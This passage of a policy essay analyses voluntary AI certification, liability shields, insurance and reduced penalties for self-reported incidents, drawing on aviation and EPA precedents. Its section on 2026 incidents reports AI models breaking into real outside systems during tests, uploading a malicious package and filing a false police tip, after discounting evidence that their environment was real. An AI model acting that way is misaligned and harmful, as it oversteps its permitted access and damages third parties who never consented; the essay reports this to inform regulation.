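2. A developer that wants protection applies to a certifier, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort over harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
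4. The commission periodically audits each certifier and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. The protection does not cover conduct that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks the standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, and every developer that the certifier covers then loses its protection.

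Ball's scheme protects certified developers from only some lawsuits. If a criminal uses a certified developer's model to defraud someone, the victim can't sue the developer. But if a model escapes from the developer's own test environment and starts defrauding people, the victims can sue. The scheme would therefore not have protected the companies whose models broke into outside computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Developers can also still be held liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

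Ball's main argument is that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer misuses electricity. Intelligence has even more uses, so it is hard to name a misuse that a developer could not have foreseen. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's account, about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

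Ball acknowledges that the comparison with utilities is limited because many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. In his scheme, the certifier has to provide that regulation, so the value of exchanging liability protection for certification depends on the certifier's standards.

Ball also describes weaker versions. The exemption could apply only below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the protection could end, or courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Another version would drop the exemption and apply that presumption to every claim, but Ball expects that some companies might decline to join in that case.

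### How California removed the protection

California's Senate Bill 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, initially resembled Ball's idea. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated the certifiers. Each designation would have lasted three years, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the reward as "civil immunity". Legally, it was an affirmative defence, so a certified developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage even if the plaintiff's account was true.

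The protection then shrank, according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An amendment replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a plaintiff could still win by proving carelessness. A later rewrite, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) dates to 5 January 2026, dropped the presumption too and renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations".

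By July several AI safety groups supported the bill and several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It passed on 30 August by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records, and became law on 9 September. Only the liability shield failed, though some commentary describes SB 813 itself as having failed.

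The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving certifiers. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a judge or jury can consider it and still find against the developer.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law signed by Governor Ned Lamont, included a pilot programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The legislature soon replaced that version. The current text, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve at most five certifiers.

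A developer whose model passes certification can use that result as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, provided the certifier was approved to assess that kind of harm. The developer can't use this evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier about something important, or failed to make a correction the certifier required. The developer also can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency.

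Fathom calls this "evidentiary support" and a meaningful incentive to take part. That seems optimistic, because courts often already let defendants in negligence cases show that they followed recognised standards, so verification may give a developer little extra protection. The pilot's rules also don't keep a certifier's unfavourable findings out of court, and those might help a plaintiff more than the certificate helps the developer.

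The pilot may also suit stable products better than frequently updated ones. Certifiers verify individual models and must have procedures to reassess a model after any material change, such as to its training data or intended use. Ball notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, which is one reason his scheme certifies companies rather than models. A firm with one stable product could keep its verification more cheaply than a frontier developer.

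| Scheme | Who approves certifiers | What certification does in court | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | A government commission | Blocks tort claims over misuse by others | Not enacted in this form |
| SB 813, March 2025 | California's attorney general | Defeats claims for injury and property damage | Replaced by amendment |
| SB 813, next version | California's attorney general | Creates a presumption of reasonable care | Dropped in January 2026 |
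| SB 813, final version | California's Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant but not conclusive | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Serves as evidence in some private suits | Due to start in October 2027 |

Other legislators have taken up private certification without offering liability protection in return. Fathom reports that Virginia's governor signed a law in spring 2026 that requires a state commission to study private certifiers. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by LawAI. A mandatory scheme doesn't need to reward developers for joining, and risky developers can't opt out.

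### Who gains most from protection

Protection from lawsuits works much like a payment per problem because it is worth most to the developers most likely to be sued. Suppose each problem in the base model also causes an incident for which the developer would owe $20 million in damages, and a certificate removes all of that liability. The protection is then worth 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million to the safe developer and 0.40 × $20 million = $8 million to the risky one. Joining costs the safe developer $1.5 million and the risky one $5 million, including the expected loss from what inspectors find, so only the risky developer applies.

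One way liability protection differs from a cash payment is that injured people bear the cost instead of the government. If 20 risky developers joined and all received certificates, their expected damages would fall by 160, and injured people would receive that much less. Because the government doesn't pay for the protection, it may be too generous with it.

The other difference is that relief never makes a problem profitable, because it can't exceed what the developer would have owed. In this example, a developer outside the scheme loses 20 from an incident, while one inside it loses 10 from the inspectors' finding. The developer inside the scheme therefore still has a reason to prevent problems, though a weaker one.

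Under weaker protection, neither developer might join. If a presumption of reasonable care saved a developer half of its damages on average, it would be worth 0.5 to the safe developer and 4 to the risky one, which is too little to attract either. If a certificate that only counts as evidence saved a tenth, it would be worth 0.1 and 0.8. These fractions are invented, but they suggest that the legal protection California and Connecticut now offer is too weak to attract developers on its own.

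### When lawsuits follow money

Ball gives a reason to doubt the example's assumption that the riskiest developers face the most lawsuits. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever can pay, even if someone else is more to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If a business had deployed Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

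A safe but wealthy developer might therefore have a 10 percent chance of a costly lawsuit, even though inspectors would find a problem only 5 percent of the time. Relief of 20 would have an expected value of 2, which exceeds the developer's joining cost of 1.5, so the developer applies. If Ball is right about how plaintiffs choose their targets, protection attracts large companies as well as risky ones, and adverse selection is milder.

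Liability protection is worth little to small developers. A company with assets of 5 can't pay damages of 20, so protection saves it at most 5. Even with a 40 percent chance of an incident, the protection is worth only 2, less than the joining cost of 5. A small, dangerous developer would therefore stay out, and its victims could sue but might recover little.

The same reasoning applies to big companies if the harm is large enough. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that a catastrophe would bankrupt most AI developers, and that firms tend to ignore risks of that size because planning for them seems pointless. He concludes that liability does less for safety than its supporters hope. But this argument also weakens his offer of liability protection, since a company that ignores the threat of a ruinous lawsuit won't do much to remove it. One reader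 worries that laboratories close to a transformative system would not opt in because they do not fear liability.

### What an accurate certifier changes

Suppose the certifier no longer passes every applicant, but passes safe developers 90 percent of the time and risky ones 20 percent of the time. The expected value of the relief is now 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a safe applicant and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for a risky one. Both still pay their full joining cost, 1.5 for the safe developer and 5 for the risky one, because the inspection happens whether they pass or not. Neither applies, because joining would cost each of them more than the relief is worth.

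Accurate certification therefore keeps risky developers out but doesn't attract safe ones. Protection is worth at most 1 to them, because that is all they expect to lose in court without it, so they wouldn't seek certification even if the certifier were perfect.

At these pass rates, raising relief to between about 33 and 62.5 per incident would attract safe developers but not risky ones. But relief can't exceed the damages a developer owes, so if the typical incident costs 20, protection can offer at most 20.

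Safe developers need an incentive beyond legal relief to apply for certification. The most likely one is extra business, because companies or government departments may prefer certified suppliers. If a certificate brings in sales worth S, a safe developer expects 0.9 × (1 + S) from applying and joins when S is at least 0.67. A risky developer expects 0.2 × (8 + S) and joins only when S is at least 17. Any S between 0.67 and 17 attracts only safe developers, and this range is wide enough that a government would not need to know the exact value.

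Supporters of these schemes expect a commercial benefit. Ball thinks that AI companies will depend on their reputations when they sell to businesses in regulated industries, and that a certificate could matter more to them than an ordinary fine. Fathom describes certification as a trusted seal of approval. But no AI scheme of this kind has started, so neither has evidence from one. A government could create the benefit itself by buying AI systems only from certified developers, though neither the California law nor the Connecticut pilot does this.

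A risky developer could also pass by becoming safer, which is what Ball wants. However, ordinary liability already rewards this, because cutting the chance of an incident from 40 to 5 percent saves an uncertified developer 7 in expected damages.

That reward mostly disappears after certification. If carelessness raises a developer's risk from 5 to 40 percent, its expected damages rise by 7 if it is uncertified, but if it is certified they don't rise until someone notices. The carelessness is a hidden action, and with yearly audits it could go undetected for months. One reader of Hyperdimensional similarly objects that regulations can't cover every risk, and that the threat of paying for bad outcomes makes companies think about dangers that no standard lists. Ball's exclusion for gross negligence restores some of that threat, but ordinary carelessness remains protected.

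A regulator that wants to learn about dangers also needs to know what certifiers find. California requires certifiers to report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on their findings about particular systems. Connecticut's certifiers must share data with the department, which could make the pilot more useful for learning about dangers even if few developers join.

### Developers choose and pay their certifiers

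Everything above depends on the certifier's accuracy, which developers have some influence over. The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives certifiers a reason to keep their standards low to win business.

Suppose a lax certifier passes risky developers 70 percent of the time. Liability relief is then worth 5.6 to them, which exceeds their joining cost of 5, so they apply. Safe developers gain almost nothing from lax standards because they would probably pass anyway. A certifier that competes on leniency therefore attracts mainly risky developers. A single lax certifier is enough to bring them into the program, because developers can choose their certifier.

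California's law partly addresses the conflict. A certifier may accept payment from the developer at market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The certifier also must not depend on the developer for its operations or management. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular verdict, but it can still hire a different certifier the next year, and a certifier that knows this might be lenient even without an agreement.

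Ball's main reply is the threat of revocation. If a lenient certifier approves two companies and one of them causes serious harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and the other company loses its protection too. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. In the newsletter discussion, Ball adds that revocation would have serious downsides for a state, so it would happen only after very serious harm. He says this gives certifiers a reason to worry most about major dangers.

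In the model, a risky developer that relies on the lax certifier has a net gain of only 0.6. The threat of revocation deters it from applying if the chance of losing the whole benefit is more than about 11 percent. That threshold is fairly low, which supports Ball's argument.

But commercial benefits make the threat of revocation less effective. If the certificate brings in sales worth 5, applying to the lax certifier is worth 0.7 × (8 + 5) = 9.1 to the risky developer. The chance of revocation would then have to exceed 45 percent to deter the developer. So the sales that a scheme needs to attract safe developers also make a lax certifier more attractive to risky ones.

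If revoking a developer's certification removes its protection only for future incidents, the developer is still protected for the incident that led to the revocation. Ball suggests that companies could become retroactively liable for harm bad enough to end their certification. A government might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covers most of the industry, because innocent companies would immediately lose their protection. Connecticut's limit of five certifiers makes this problem more likely than it would be in a market with many certifiers.

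### Who checks the certifiers

Supporters also rely on government oversight of certifiers. In Ball's scheme, the commission investigates certifiers and reviews their licences, and he describes the combined scrutiny from every participating state as "a TON of oversight". In Connecticut, the commissioner of consumer protection can suspend or remove a certifier if its process is misleading or it turns out not to be independent. The commissioner can also do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the certifier was supposed to assess and that harm reflects a serious flaw in the certifier's methods.

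These powers may be hard to use well. According to Fathom, the state sets the safety goals and certifiers work out the technical criteria. But under the Connecticut act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets for judging it. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. It must do so "within available appropriations", so the act guarantees no extra money for experts who could tell a demanding target from an easy one.

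A reader of Hyperdimensional who works in mortgage finance gives an example that fits the prediction that weak supervision attracts weak participants. American mortgage lenders decide which borrowers to accept, within rules set by government-backed institutions. The reader considers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fairly good at monitoring lenders, but says that Ginnie Mae has always been understaffed and that lenders in its main programmes tend to be smaller and less well funded. This is one person's account, and those programmes may attract such lenders for other reasons.

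The reader also warns that bad loans can take years to fail, because even doubtful borrowers keep paying while the economy is good. An AI certifier could likewise look competent for years if serious incidents are rare. Connecticut plans to evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. The evaluators may consider how many companies took part, but they would have to compare participants with similar developers that stayed out to tell whether the scheme attracted safe or risky companies.

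Too little government oversight of private certifiers can also cause legal trouble. Reason Foundation points to FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with a brokerage that objected to being expelled by FINRA without enough government supervision. Reason Foundation warns that AI certifiers could face similar challenges if they gained enforcement powers without clear limits.

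### Insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims with its own capital, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. A certifier that makes the same mistake may lose its licence, but it doesn't have to compensate anyone.

Insurance also reverses the advantage that liability protection gives risky developers. Fully covering damages of 20 costs an insurer 1 on average for a safe developer and 8 for a risky one. Liability protection was worth the same amounts to these developers, but under insurance they pay them as premiums. A risky developer can lower its premium by becoming safer, if the insurer can see the improvement.

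If insurers can't tell safe developers from risky ones, they might charge everyone the average of 2.4. In a voluntary market, safe developers would find that a bad deal and leave, as the healthiest people did in Akerlof's account of medical insurance. If the law required insurance, safe developers would have to stay and subsidise risky ones until insurers learned to distinguish the two. That is unfair to safe developers, but it at least compensates victims.

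Ball objects on practical grounds that insurers don't want to enter this market because nobody can quantify the risks, and that they first need far more data from real use of AI. He expects some kind of price system eventually, and sees certification as a way to speed up the use that would produce the data. One reader replies that certifiers lack the same knowledge. If nobody knows enough to set a premium, it is hard to see how anyone knows enough to declare a developer safe and take away its victims' right to sue.

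Another reader suggests that wealthy investors who call AI safe should put up their own fortunes as insurance. That would test their confidence, but even a large fortune could cover only a limited amount of harm. A different reader points out that AI agents could cause enough harm to bankrupt insurers. Insurance would then neither compensate the victims nor give developers enough reason to take care.

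## Reduced penalties for each problem reported: aviation, pollution and AI incidents

When something goes wrong, a government can also reduce the penalty for a developer that reports the problem itself. Like the US Justice Department's promise of leniency, this offer does not benefit a developer with nothing to report. American regulators have made such offers to pilots since 1975 and to polluters since 1995, and economists have worked out how large the reduction should be.

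### How much to take off the penalty

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start with a regulator that inspects only some firms because inspections cost money. Suppose it catches 20 percent of violations and fines each one 10. A firm that breaks the rule expects to pay 2, so it breaks the rule only if it gains at least that much. The regulator then offers to charge 2 to any firm that reports its own violation. Breaking the rule still costs 2 on average, so firms do it as often as before, but those that do may as well report.

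If 30 of 100 firms break the rule and there is no self-reporting, a regulator that inspects 20 firms catches 6 violators on average, who pay a total of 60. With self-reporting, all 30 violators come forward and together pay the same 60. The regulator then has to inspect only 14 firms, 20 percent of the other 70. It saves 6 inspections and learns about 30 violations instead of 6.

In this model, no firm would have a reason to report if the regulator stopped its inspections. The inspections look like a waste only because all 14 firms that the regulator inspects have obeyed the rule.

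The reduced penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the full penalty is 10 and the chance of detection is 80 percent, a firm that reports should pay 8. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses while the police have little evidence and a small one for someone who waits until they have plenty. The penalty for reporting also has to be lower if inspectors miss violations. If the chance of inspection is 20 percent and inspectors overlook a quarter of the violations at the firms they inspect, a firm that stays silent pays 1.5 on average, so a firm that reports should pay 1.5 as well.

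Unlike a payment for each problem reported, a reduced penalty doesn't make problems profitable, because the firm still pays something. However, it works only if firms expect hiding a problem to cost them more than reporting it, so it depends on inspections and fines that most AI regulators don't yet have.

Handling reports also costs money. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, self-reporting saves money at a 20 percent detection rate only if handling a report costs less than a quarter as much as an inspection. They also note that early news of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage, a benefit the formula leaves out. Early warning could be the main benefit in AI, where other developers may be able to fix the same flaw before anyone exploits it.

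### Who reports

The calculation assumes that every firm faces the same chance of detection. Suppose instead that one firm sees a 40 percent chance that inspectors will find its violation, while another has hidden its violation so well that the chance is 5 percent. The expected penalty for staying silent is 4 for the first firm and 0.5 for the second. If the penalty for reporting is 2, only the first firm reports.

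The regulator therefore hears mostly about problems it had a good chance of finding anyway. This adverse selection differs from the kind in the earlier sections because it depends on how visible a developer's problems are. Of two equally risky developers, only the one whose problems are easy to see will report them.

Lowering the penalty for reporting to 0.5 would get the second firm to report, but the first firm's penalty would fall from 4 to 0.5. Better inspections would get the second firm to report without this drawback. Kaplow and Shavell mention other reasons people don't report that neither measure would directly address. Some people underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, and some don't know they have broken a rule.

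### Aviation: reports go to an agency that cannot punish

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can report an aviation safety problem to NASA. NASA can't punish the people who report, and it doesn't reveal their identities to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects reporters' identities. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, then publishes what it has learned. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still attached.

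The receipt becomes valuable if the FAA learns about the violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action in the previous five years.
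- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The receipt works like insurance against detection. A pilot who faces a fine of 10 and a 20 percent chance of detection avoids an expected fine of 2 by reporting, and one with a 1 percent chance avoids 0.1. Filling in a form takes little effort and doesn't make a penalty any more likely, so even 0.1 may be enough to make reporting worthwhile. The system should therefore receive reports of mistakes that nobody else would have noticed, which firms in Kaplow and Shavell's model would not report.

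The drawback is weaker deterrence, since a pilot who reports a violation avoids the entire penalty. The FAA limits this effect by excluding deliberate violations and people with a recent violation on record. Because the agency can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, a pilot can probably use the waiver only once in five years.

NASA is confident in the design and has presented it as a model for other fields (NASA, 2021). Its effect on safety is less certain. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 finding by the US government's auditors that neither agency had a formal national programme to measure how well the system worked.

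### Pollution: reports go to the enforcer

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks firms to report violations directly to it, even though it could fine them. Under its audit policy, it reduces or waives the penalty if a firm promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution.

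To get the full reduction, a firm must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system and disclose it before the EPA would probably have found it. The second requirement is meant to exclude firms that confess because an inspection is imminent, but it also excludes some of the firms with the strongest reason to confess.

| | Aviation | Pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | EPA |
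| Does the enforcer learn who reported? | No, except for crimes and accidents | Yes |
| Deadline | 10 days | 21 days after discovery |
| Reward | No fine or suspension | Reduced or no penalty |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence | Crimes, serious harm, imminent danger |
| Limit on repeat use | No FAA finding of a violation in five years | No similar violation at the facility in three years |

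The three-year limit comes from *Looking for Trouble*, NMFRC's guide for the metal-finishing industry. The guide also lists companies with two or more environmental enforcement actions in five years as ineligible.

More than 10,000 organisations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995, according to an undated article in the National Law Review. In 2005, only about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities that the EPA regulates disclosed a violation.

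### Which polluters came forward

In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short review the early research and conclude that companies report their own violations mainly when they fear detection. Their earlier study found that a facility was more likely to disclose a violation after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled it out for extra scrutiny. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies that regulators had caught. Those that disclosed were more likely to be in industries and regions with many inspections.

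*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the audit policy. It compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators caught in the same period. The comparison group may partly explain the result, because companies that regulators caught had probably faced plenty of scrutiny themselves and so are a poor guide to what happens when there is none. But Stretesky and Gabriel also used companies that had been caught, so this can't be the full explanation. Overall, the evidence is mixed but favors the theory.

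The same study finds that large companies used the policy more than small ones. A large company is more likely to have staff who look for violations and know about the policy. The EPA has tried to reach small companies too. According to its website, it offers to eliminate or significantly reduce penalties for businesses with 100 or fewer employees that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

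### What they did afterwards

A firm that reports one violation might be careful and honest, or it might have many more violations. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make her less suspicious, while another said that a facility with one mistake probably had others.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested which view was right. They matched facilities that disclosed violations with others in the same industry with the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. Of the 19,986 facilities in the matched sample, 688 had disclosed violations. For facilities in the sample that had to publish data on toxic chemicals, the researchers counted releases from abnormal events, such as a ruptured tank.

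After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer of these releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer per year from an average of 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17 percent less often, although the EPA had never promised fewer inspections.

Accidental releases are a better measure than recorded violations, which fall if inspectors visit less often or become more lenient. The measure is still imperfect because facilities report the releases themselves. Managers who had already decided to improve safety might have disclosed a violation as part of that effort, in which case the policy did not cause all of the improvement. The trend in releases over the previous two years was no different at facilities that disclosed than at those that didn't, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

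The averages combine facilities with very different results. Among facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before, releases fell by 23 percent and so did inspections. Among those with a worse record, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily be due to chance, and there was no sign of fewer inspections.

These results are encouraging for a regulator that wants to recognise safe firms, because disclosure by a firm with a clean record predicted fewer accidents. They are less encouraging for one that wants to make risky firms safer. Firms with bad records also disclosed, but disclosing did not measurably improve their behaviour. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version of the study, concludes that firms that disclosed improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that they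 deserved the lighter scrutiny they received.

### Protecting reports of AI incidents

As with environmental audits, developers may keep quiet about an AI incident, or avoid investigating it, if they fear that regulators or injured people will use the report against them. Legal protection for reports is meant to remove that fear.

Protection can cover the report or the conduct it describes. If it covers only the report, nobody can use the report as evidence, but a regulator or victim who learns about the incident another way can still act. Victims lose little, because without protection the report might never have existed. If protection covers the conduct, as the FAA's waiver does, the developer escapes a penalty even when the regulator has its own evidence. A regulator can waive its own fines, but blocking a private person's claim for damages would take a law like those in the previous section.

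*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim distinguish between systems that help people learn from incidents and systems that hold someone responsible. Few systems do both, because companies won't volunteer reports if they expect fines for what they disclose. They suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as one for confidential reports from industry and another in which citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

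Thousands of firms have reported to the EPA even though it can fine them, so the conflict does not seem to be absolute. But the aviation model may be hard to copy. There are many thousands of pilots and only a few frontier developers, so readers might guess which company an anonymous report came from. Aviation reports also come mostly from individuals who worry about their licences. An engineer at an AI company may worry more about retaliation from their employer, which isn't bound by a regulator's promise of leniency.

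Wei and Heim also stress the value of collecting reports from many sources. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and one study estimated that its systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots are rarely at fault in these collisions, however, so this figure is weak evidence of how often people report their own mistakes.

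Mandatory and voluntary channels can work together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses thresholds that could determine which companies must report, such as the computing power used to train a model or its number of users. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, who can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. It adds that existing regulators could often act on reported risks without new AI-specific powers.

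One sensible approach would require reports of actual harm and protect voluntary reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. LawAI's commentary shows that state laws already require much of the reporting on actual harm. Developers have the most freedom to stay silent about near misses, and leniency in those cases does the least harm to victims.

### The break-ins of 2026

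Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

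Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed the same about its Gemini model, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Nothing suggests that an offer of reduced penalties prompted any of these disclosures.

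In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. People who run or use such a repository can find the package themselves, but they then have to trace it to Anthropic. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a confession is especially useful at this stage because it ends the search for whoever was responsible.

A modest penalty reduction could be enough to get a developer in this position to report. Suppose it faces a fine of 10 and also loses 5 in business if the incident becomes public. If the repository's operators have an 80 percent chance of discovering the source, silence has an expected cost of 0.8 × 15 = 12. Reporting costs the 5 in lost business plus any fine, so the developer will report if that fine is 7 or less. A full waiver would give up 7 in fines that could be collected without deterring the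 report.

PYMNTS reported that some of the organisations AI models broke into in 2026 never noticed. If the chance of discovery is only 10 percent, a developer expects to lose 1.5 by staying silent. Reporting would lose it 5 from publicity alone, even if the regulator waived the whole penalty. The regulator would have to pay the developer at least 3.5 to make reporting worthwhile, which would again raise the problem of rewarding failures.

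A confidential report would work better. If the developer avoids both the fine and the publicity, it loses almost nothing by reporting, compared with 1.5 by staying silent. The victim still needs to know about the break-in so that it can repair its systems, and it might then tell others or sue. So the scheme could keep the developer's name from the public, but it could not guarantee complete secrecy without leaving the victim at risk.

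Reduced penalties also can't speed up a report of a problem the developer hasn't noticed. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip all along but apparently did not know what it was.

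A deadline that starts only when a developer discovers an incident would do little to reduce such delays, and might reward a developer for not looking. A deadline like the FAA's, which starts when a person should have known, would give developers a reason to monitor their models. But a regulator would have to decide how quickly a competent developer would have noticed the incident, and there is little agreed practice to base that on.

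### Does leniency excuse harm?

Someone hurt by an AI system may object that confessing should not reduce the developer's punishment. Kaplow and Shavell answer that the average penalty stays the same because more violators pay it. This is convincing only if the regulator sets the reduction correctly. If it charges 1 when the penalty should be 2, developers will take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

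The aviation and pollution schemes deal with the objection by excluding the worst cases. The EPA may also require a firm to pay back what it saved by breaking a rule, so that it can't profit from the violation and confess later. But excluding serious harm removes the reward for reporting the incidents that matter most. A regulator that does this has to make those reports mandatory and set the penalties for not reporting high enough that developers comply.

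Limits on repeat use of penalty relief stop a careless company from repeating violations and reporting each one to reduce the penalty. These limits would be difficult to apply to AI. Anthropic's four incidents all involved tests that should not have had an internet connection. If a regulator treated them as four similar violations, only the first would qualify for relief, and a developer that had reported one would have less reason to look for others. Regulators would do better to treat incidents with a common cause as one problem if the developer reports them together, and to apply the limit only if the problem recurs after the developer claims to have fixed it.

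### Reports of trivial problems

A scheme can also attract many reports and still leave most of the serious problems unreported. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) finds that the violations firms report under the EPA's policy are typically minor. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* finds that companies tended to use the policy for failures to file reports, and less for more serious violations of emission limits or permits. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working*, the EPA said in 2008 that many disclosures concerned minor paperwork problems, although a few involved serious violations and fines of several million dollars.

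Some reports of small problems are useful, since a near miss in AI may look trivial until several developers report the same one. But they become a burden if they take time away from studying serious problems. The EPA has reduced this burden with an online system that quickly resolves some routine disclosures of minor violations. For most other disclosures, the *National Law Review* article explains, the system only sends a letter, and the EPA doesn't decide whether the firm qualifies for relief unless it later considers enforcement. A firm with a more serious violation may therefore wait years without knowing whether it will get relief. An AI regulator could instead give its fastest, firmest promises to developers that report dangerous flaws.

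In 2008 the EPA also began encouraging companies to audit facilities they had recently bought. A new owner wants to know what it has bought, and it can report serious violations without admitting its own fault. A company that buys an AI start-up is in a similar position.

Another approach is to give credit for how accurate a report is. The developer could state the probability that an independent tester will manage to cause serious harm with the flaw in a controlled setting. The regulator would make its own estimate from past reports before reading the developer's. After the test, the outcome counts as 1 if the tester succeeds and 0 if not. Each side's error is the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome. To calculate the developer's credit, the regulator subtracts the developer's error from its own and multiplies the result by 100.

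Suppose the regulator's estimate is 2 percent. If the true probability is 30 percent and the developer reports 30 percent, it earns an average credit of 100 × (0.30 − 0.02)² = 7.84. If it reports 5 percent instead, it earns only 1.59. For a trivial flaw with a true probability of 1 percent, the developer earns 0.01 by reporting 1 percent and loses 8.4 by reporting 30 percent. Developers therefore do best by honestly reporting flaws that the regulator would have underestimated.

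The credit should only reduce the penalty for the reported problem, and never exceed it, so that developers can't profit by creating flaws to report. Because of that cap, the credit won't attract developers that expect no penalty. The scheme also needs testers who can reliably find serious flaws, because a developer that honestly reports a 30 percent danger would lose credit if incompetent testers missed it.

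## What happened when a Medicare payment scheme became optional

A government may also want a voluntary scheme to change how participants behave. To judge whether it does, researchers need to know how the organisations that stayed out would have behaved inside it, which they normally cannot find out.

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, accidentally created an exception. In 2016 it required hospitals in randomly chosen areas to accept a new way of being paid for hip and knee replacements. Less than two years later, it announced that hospitals in half of those areas could leave the scheme. Researchers had therefore seen how both the hospitals that left and those that stayed behaved when they had no choice.

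### How the scheme worked

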